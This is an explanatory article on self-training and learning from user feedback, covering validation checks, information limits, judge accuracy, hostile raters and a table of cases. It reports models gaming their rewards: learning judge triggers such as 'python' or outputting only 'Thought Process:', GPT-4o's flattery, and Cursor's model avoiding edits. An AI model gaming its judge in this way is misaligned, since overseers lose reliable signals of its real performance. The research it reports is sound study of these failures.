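The check accepted only 22 of 936 updates from generated text for the smallest model and 18 of 312 for the 760-million-parameter one. The models ended within 0.07 nats of those that had only read. The check accepted 89 of 113 updates from real text, so it wasn't rejecting everything, and the model then predicted slightly better than one that had kept all 113.

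On average, each update made the model better at predicting the chunk the update came from but worse at predicting the next real passage, so an update's fit to its own source can't replace this test. In one experiment, all 113 updates passed when tested separately against the same starting weights, but applying them together left the model 1.09 nats worse than if it had learned nothing. Settlement avoids this problem by testing each change on top of those it has already accepted.

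If a developer knows for certain which text is real, it is simpler to train only on that text, and this worked slightly better in the experiments. Settlement had a clear advantage only when about 39% or more of the origin labels were wrong. But these labels are useless for an agent that learns entirely from its own actions, because every example has the same label.

The team therefore also tried the method on agents, keeping a batch of updates only if the agent did better on a set of validation tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a 27-billion-parameter model completed 86.8% of new tasks without any learning. When it learned from all its own actions, using the smaller of two update sizes, the average across three runs fell to 27.6%, and two of the runs completed no tasks. With the validation check, the average was 91.0%. Over the whole set of tasks, the advantage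 over not learning was too small to be reliable, so there is stronger evidence that the check prevents failure than that it improves performance.

In WebShop, the simulated shop that Kongsilp used, learning from every action raised the average reward from 0.33 to 0.44 but reduced perfect purchases from 16.0% to 10.5%. A developer who watched only the average would have missed this drop. Keeping only the updates that passed a check on reward gave 18.5% perfect purchases, although the validation and test tasks may have overlapped.

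### What carries over to products that learn from users

No ordinary product works like the worst condition in these experiments, in which the model wrote continuously for 105 chunks with no new questions, no reactions and nobody choosing which text it should learn from. A chatbot gets a new prompt in every conversation, and its developer usually trains it on selected answers and tests the result before release. The losses of 3 or 6 nats therefore don't show how much a chatbot would deteriorate between monthly updates. They also measure how well a model predicts old books, which is only loosely related to how good its answers are.

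Selecting the training examples makes a particularly large difference. BlenderBot 3x and Kongsilp's shopping model both improved by training on their own output when a good judge chose the examples. The theories of collapse mostly leave out this selection, so they apply best to products trained on their own answers without it.

A company can apply the frozen-writer result by generating training text with one fixed version of a model, so that the model in training can't alter the text. This breaks the loop within that round of training but doesn't remove faults the fixed version already has, as OpenAI found with its goblins. If each new model writes the training text for the next, the loop returns, but runs more slowly.

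The results on spacing suggest including some outside material in every update instead of relying on an occasional large correction. This is most relevant to products that update often, such as Cursor's coding models or the system by Fallah and colleagues that trains in the background during use. Nobody has established how much outside material a product would need, and the figure of 21 chunks in 105 shouldn't be treated as a recommendation.

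Users can supply some of that outside material. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of genuine human interaction with AI systems would become more valuable as model-written text spread. But user messages also include scripted prompts and text pasted from other chatbots, so a developer who counts every message as genuine will overestimate how much outside material the model is learning from.

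Testing updates also makes sense for commercial products, but the test has to match the product. Predicting a passage from a novel wouldn't reveal flattery or a false claim that a booking had succeeded. The ALFWorld version, which tested whether the agent completed its tasks, is closer to what a company would need. The 113 updates passed separately but failed together, which suggests that when a release combines several changes, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the complete version that users will get most needs testing.

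## Does the quality of input limit the quality of output?

"Garbage in, garbage out" is an old rule in computing, and many people apply it to models that learn from their users. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly claims that self-improvement is "fundamentally bounded by the quality of data acquired".

The argument that input quality limits output quality starts from the premise that a model can learn from its users only what their input contains. Poor or automated input contains little information about what people need, so by this argument a model that learns from it can't become better than the input.

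The claim that a model learns only what its input contains is nearly a mathematical theorem. Poor input sometimes contains little information, but not always. Even if both claims always held, poor input from users wouldn't necessarily limit the quality of a model's output, because the model has other sources of information.

### The data processing inequality

Processing data can't add information about the data's source. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. Software can make a blurry photograph look sharper, but it can't recover a number plate that the camera didn't capture.

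Let $N$ be what users need, $F$ their feedback and $M$ the model after training. If the feedback is the model's only source of information about those needs, then

$$I(N;M) \le I(N;F).$$

Here $I(N;F)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing $F$ reduces uncertainty about $N$. Suppose a user wants either short or long answers, and both are equally likely. Learning which one the user wants provides one bit. A rating that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits, and a random click provides none. A rating that is always wrong provides a full bit, as long as the developer knows it is always wrong.

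The quality of users' input limits what a system can learn from them. If nobody's feedback shows that people want metric units, no training method can learn that preference from the feedback. The customers in Kongsilp's last experiment couldn't see whether the agent had changed the right booking, so their thanks could reveal little about whether it had.

But a language model has usually read a large part of the internet before it meets its first user, and the judge that selects its training examples may know things that neither the model nor the users do. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the limit to cover this. In the letters used here, it becomes

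$$I(N;M) \le I(N;D) + I(N;S \mid D),$$

where $D$ is all the data the model learns from, including its original training text, and $S$ is an outside signal such as a test result. The last term is what the signal adds to the data. If it is zero, a model that trains only on its own output can't gain information about the task from one round to the next.

Li, Sun and Deng describe a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to guess from the conversation. Each new version trained on the previous version's judgments. The answers stayed the same, but the judge became stricter every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though its individual criticisms still looked reasonable. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) warns of the same problem. When one family of models proposes the answers, sets the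 target and judges the result, a rising score may only mean that the models agree with one another more.

The inequality doesn't limit the quality of answers, even when the model receives no new information. Training a model towards its own most common answer to each question, as Wang and colleagues did, can make it more accurate for a while, though it can't correct the model on questions where that answer is wrong.

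Computation can also turn information that a model already has into a form it can use. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of board games and learned to play them better than any human by playing against itself. Under standard information theory, it would count as having learned almost nothing, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper proposes instead measuring how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, but notes that a high value doesn't guarantee that the structure helps with any particular task.

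### Poor questions, wrong answers and checked guesses

A poor question can get a good answer, as long as it shows the model what to work on. If someone types "how meny days feb 1900", a competent model will answer 28, and a calendar program can confirm it.

Wrong answers can be useful too, if they are labeled as wrong. BlenderBot 3x improved partly because it was trained to avoid its predecessor's bad replies. How much a label helps depends on how many other answers are possible. Rejecting 29 identifies the answer if the only other candidate is 28, but leaves 999 candidates if the answer could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000.

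Input limits output most directly when the model imitates it, which is why copying users' messages made BlenderBot worse. But the effect depends on the setting, and Xu and colleagues note that imitating users had greatly improved LIGHT, an earlier system in which both sides of the conversation did much the same thing.

The hardest example for the argument is a model that learns from its own checked guesses. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth on 20.2% of problems. The model could often produce a good answer but often failed to pick it out. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate on 60.4% of problems, but the one it ranked as most likely was that accurate on only 19.2%.

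The researchers then had the model generate training data for a new one. Trained on unchecked data, the new model was worse than the old one even after 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the old model had learned from. When a perfect check kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

A generator can learn a surprising amount from a judge that only accepts or rejects its outputs. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a judge kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's images for retraining. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of error, not far from the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. The judge had been trained on those 60,000 digits, so the generator benefited from them indirectly.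 Judges trained on fewer real images helped less, and some made the generator worse.

If a model never produces a correct answer, even a perfect judge has nothing to accept, so answers have to come from an outside source. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Collapse* that most of these outside answers can be wrong. In their procedure, the model attempts each prompt many times, a perfect judge keeps a correct answer if there is one, and the prompts still unsolved go to the outside source. If a fraction $\beta$ of that source's answers is correct, the model eventually answers almost every prompt correctly.

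The method needs a lot of computation when $\beta$ is small. For 1,000 prompts, a source that is right 5% of the time and a target of 90% correct answers, the paper's formulas guarantee success after 101 rounds, with 323 attempts per prompt in each round. The proof assumes that the model can reproduce its training data exactly, and it covers only the prompts used in training. It shows that poor outside answers needn't limit the result if the check is reliable, but most conversations have no such check.

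### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of successful attempts and 5% of failures. If a share $s$ of attempts succeeds, the share of good examples among those it accepts is

$$\frac{0.6\,s}{0.6\,s + 0.05\,(1-s)}.$$

When 20% of attempts succeed, 75% of the accepted examples are good. When only 5% succeed, about 39% are good, even though the judge is equally accurate, because more of the attempts it checks are failures. The table, whose counts are rounded, also includes a stricter judge.

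| Judge accepts | Attempts that succeed | Good examples per 1,000 attempts | Bad examples per 1,000 attempts | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of successes, 5% of failures | 20% | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 60% of successes, 5% of failures | 5% | 30 | 48 | 39% |
| 30% of successes, 1% of failures | 20% | 60 | 8 | 88% |
| 30% of successes, 1% of failures | 5% | 15 | 10 | 61% |

This can make a decline self-reinforcing. If a bad update lowers the success rate, the next batch of training examples contains fewer good examples and a larger share of failures, which may lower the success rate again. One of Kongsilp's customer-service models declined this way, succeeding in 17% of its practice conversations in the first five days and in fewer than 1% by days 21 to 25.

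A batch that is 39% good is still far better than a model that succeeds 5% of the time, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that a decline must follow. If the next model copied the batch exactly, it would succeed 39% of the time, and the model after that would succeed 88% of the time. The batch would do harm only if its failures did disproportionate damage or the judge got worse.

Feng and colleagues analysed a case in which the failures do add up. Their model chooses between two labels and has unlimited training data, so it learns whichever label is more common among the accepted examples. If the judge accepts a share $\phi$ of correct labels and $\psi$ of wrong ones, training works as long as the original error rate is below

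$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

For the judge in the example, this is 92.3%, so at least 7.7% of the labels must be right to begin with. The model becomes perfect if 20% of the initial labels are right, but learns the opposite of the truth if only 5% are.

Reinforcement learning gives a different answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied a common method that compares several attempts at the same task. They found that the share of wrong answers, $p$, changes at the rate

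$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \phi - \psi,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the model improves if the judge accepts successes more often than failures and gets worse if it does the opposite. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks showed the same switch at $J = 0$.

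For the judge in the example, $J$ is 0.55, so the model should improve whether it starts at 5% or 20%. But the formula implies that it learns about eight times more slowly at 5%, so forgetting, or anything else that damages the model, is more likely to outpace the improvement.

The two theories differ mainly in what happens to wrong answers. With two labels, every mistake on a question supports the same wrong answer. On an open question, mistakes may be scattered among hundreds of answers, so the right one can still be the most common. Kongsilp's shopping model was probably closer to the two-label case, because most of its failures were failures to buy anything.

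One judge in his customer-service experiment even had a negative $J$. Before any training, this judge, a model that read customers' reactions, approved 6% of the airline conversations in which the agent succeeded and 30% of those in which it failed. Customers may have liked the failures better because the right action in some airline tasks is to refuse the request. At a success rate of 25%, only about 6% of the accepted airline examples would be good, which may help explain why the larger agent lost nearly all its ability to do airline tasks. The estimate rests on few cases, since the judge approved only 34 conversations across all subjects.

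### Mistakes that a model can learn to cause

Both theories assume that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. But a model in training may learn what makes the judge accept a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic judges and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

Random mistakes in the rewards mostly slow learning down. In one study, a model still reached 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model's best score was 0.892 when the judge made each kind of mistake 5% of the time and 0.869 when it made each 30% of the time. These scores come from single runs, and using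 the best point of each run may hide some of the harm.

A mistake that the model can trigger is much more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a judge also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct judge. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it didn't earn enough reward. Another model was trained with a judge, also a language model, that favored answers that began like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

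A judge's accuracy can also change as the model it grades improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, presumably because better models make more convincing mistakes. A developer who measured the judge only once, before training, would have missed this drop.

Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge model that learned from the start to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Its examples of correct solutions all came from one model, which wrote at length, and its examples of incorrect solutions came from a terser one. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stayed the same, and its written reasoning still appeared to be about mathematics. Rebalancing the examples fixed the problem.

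Tests written as code can also reward faulty work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with programming tests that let some faulty solutions through. The models didn't learn to exploit the gaps, and in one of three model families the share of undeserved passes fell. But the average hid a problem on particular tasks. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

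### Where a biased judge leads

Suppose the judge's mistakes are small but always lean the same way. Yi and colleagues proved, for linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to data), that repeated selection pulls the model towards whatever the judge believes. Ignoring random noise, the path looks like

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_c + \rho\,(\theta_k - \theta_c),$$

where $\theta_k$ is the model's estimate after $k$ rounds, $\theta_c$ is the judge's belief and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1.

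Suppose the true value is 0, the judge believes it is 2, the model starts at −6 and $\rho$ is one half. The model's estimates are then −6, −2, 0, 1, 1.5, approaching 2. Its error falls to zero over the first two rounds and then grows. A developer who tested only those two rounds would conclude that the method works. The model would keep approaching the truth if the judge were unbiased, but could end up worse than it started if the judge were badly biased.

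Real training often looks similar, although bias need not be the reason. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that a model trained on its own reward-filtered answers to maths problems first improved and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier progress. This fits the theory of Yi and colleagues, in which the random noise disappears only if the batches keep growing.

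A judge can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a judge that has access to the truth and accepts an answer only if its error is below a threshold. When training updated only part of the model, lowering the threshold first reduced the model's error and then increased it. A strict judge leaves fewer examples to train on, and it can favour cases the model already handles well, from which the model has little left to learn.

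This may partly explain why Kongsilp's strictest reader failed in the long run, since it accepted only about two examples a day and training changed only a small add-on to the model. But Sheen and Zhou analysed linear regression, and nobody has tested this explanation on Kongsilp's system.

### When some of the judges are hostile

If a company trains its model on the outputs users choose, a rival could pay people to choose bad ones. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, worked out what happens when a model is repeatedly retrained on outputs chosen this way.

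Here is a simple case of their formula. Honest users are three times as likely to pick a good answer as a bad one, and hostile users are three times as likely to pick a bad one. If $g$ is the share of good answers now, $h$ is the share of hostile users and everyone chooses from a large selection, the next model's share of good answers is

$$g' = g\left[(1-h)\,\frac{3}{1+2g} + h\,\frac{1}{3-2g}\right].$$

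Starting from $g = 0.5$ with 20% hostile users, the share of good answers rises to 65% after one round and then approaches 100%. With 40% hostile users, it rises more slowly and stops at 70%. The threshold in this example is 25% hostile users. Below it, honest choices eliminate the bad answers, so the model becomes better than the choices it learned from, even if a fifth of those choices come from hostile users.

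Under Wei and Zhang's general condition, the model still moves towards what honest users want if hostile users tend to like the same outputs. If the two groups' tastes are opposed, that guarantee disappears, and adding real data to every round doesn't restore it. People who are rude to a chatbot but rate it honestly are therefore much less of a threat than polite people who rate it dishonestly. Meta's experience with BlenderBot fits this, since many of its abusive users still gave sensible ratings.

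### The cases compared

The table puts the main cases from the earlier sections next to each other.

| Case | Input | Judge | What improved or failed | How people noticed | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Public messages, many hostile | Unknown | Abusive posts, though learning from users is unproven | The posts were public | Microsoft withdrew it |
| BlenderBot 3x | Public conversations, about a quarter of them hostile | Paid raters and a reward model trained on their labels | Good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, but a smaller test model became no safer | Separate safety tests, and researchers reading the errors | Extra rules and targeted safety examples |
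| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Mostly sincere ratings | Several rewards, including one from ratings | More flattery | Complaints after release | A rollback, then tests and rewards for sycophancy |
| Cursor's Composer | Programmers' reactions to edits | A reward based on behaviour | Edits lasted slightly longer, but the model made broken tool calls and avoided edits | Monitoring | Changes to the reward |
| Training on users' replies | Complaints and corrections | Models that detect and filter feedback | Gains with strong filtering, mixed results otherwise | Comparisons with models trained without the feedback | Filtering |
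| Shopping model judging itself | Its own attempts | The same model | Rose for a week, then lost almost everything | A regular exam | The shop's true score kept another model at about 62 |
| Customer-service model | Sincere thanks from customers who couldn't see the result | A fixed model reading the reactions | Airline success fell from 25% to 2% | An exam | No tested repair |
| WildChat | Many templated prompts | None in the raw log | An early version trained a decent chatbot, but nobody has tested the later bursts | Counts of repeated openings | Caps on copies can limit the effect |
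| OpenAI's goblins | Answers from OpenAI's own models | A reward for playful style | Creature words spread to other settings | Users, staff and word counts | A new reward, filtered data and an instruction |
| *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* | The model's own text | None | Much worse prediction of real books | Tests on passages outside the training stream | A frozen writer, or a check on real text |

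Input quality doesn't distinguish the systems that kept working well from those that got worse. BlenderBot's users wrote worse messages than the bot did, yet the bot improved. GPT-4o got worse when trained on ratings that were mostly sincere, and the customers who thanked a failing agent were also sincere.

How the output was judged explains more of the results than the quality of the input does. Training held up best when the judge had good evidence about the result, such as the shop's own score, a passage of real text or paid raters reading the reply. It went wrong when the judge measured something that only usually accompanies a good result, such as a pleased user, a playful style or an absence of rejected edits.

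Keeping the judge fixed isn't enough. The readers in Kongsilp's experiments never changed during a run but could still mistake politeness for success. Even a judge that is always right can't guarantee balanced progress, as he found when he trained customer-service models only on true successes.

In nearly every case, people found the fault by looking at something the reward didn't measure. This is partly a selection effect, since the table could not include faults that nobody measured. The repairs are more informative. Most changed the judge or the reward, or added a check, without changing the users' input. Meta's reward model likewise improved far more from paid judgments than from removing suspicious users.

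The cases also differ in model size, length of training and much else, so the table can't show that the judge caused each outcome. The experiment with the frozen writer comes closest to a clean test, because it changed only whether the model could influence its own future training text. Kongsilp's comparison of judges is less clean, because the training method varied along with the judge.
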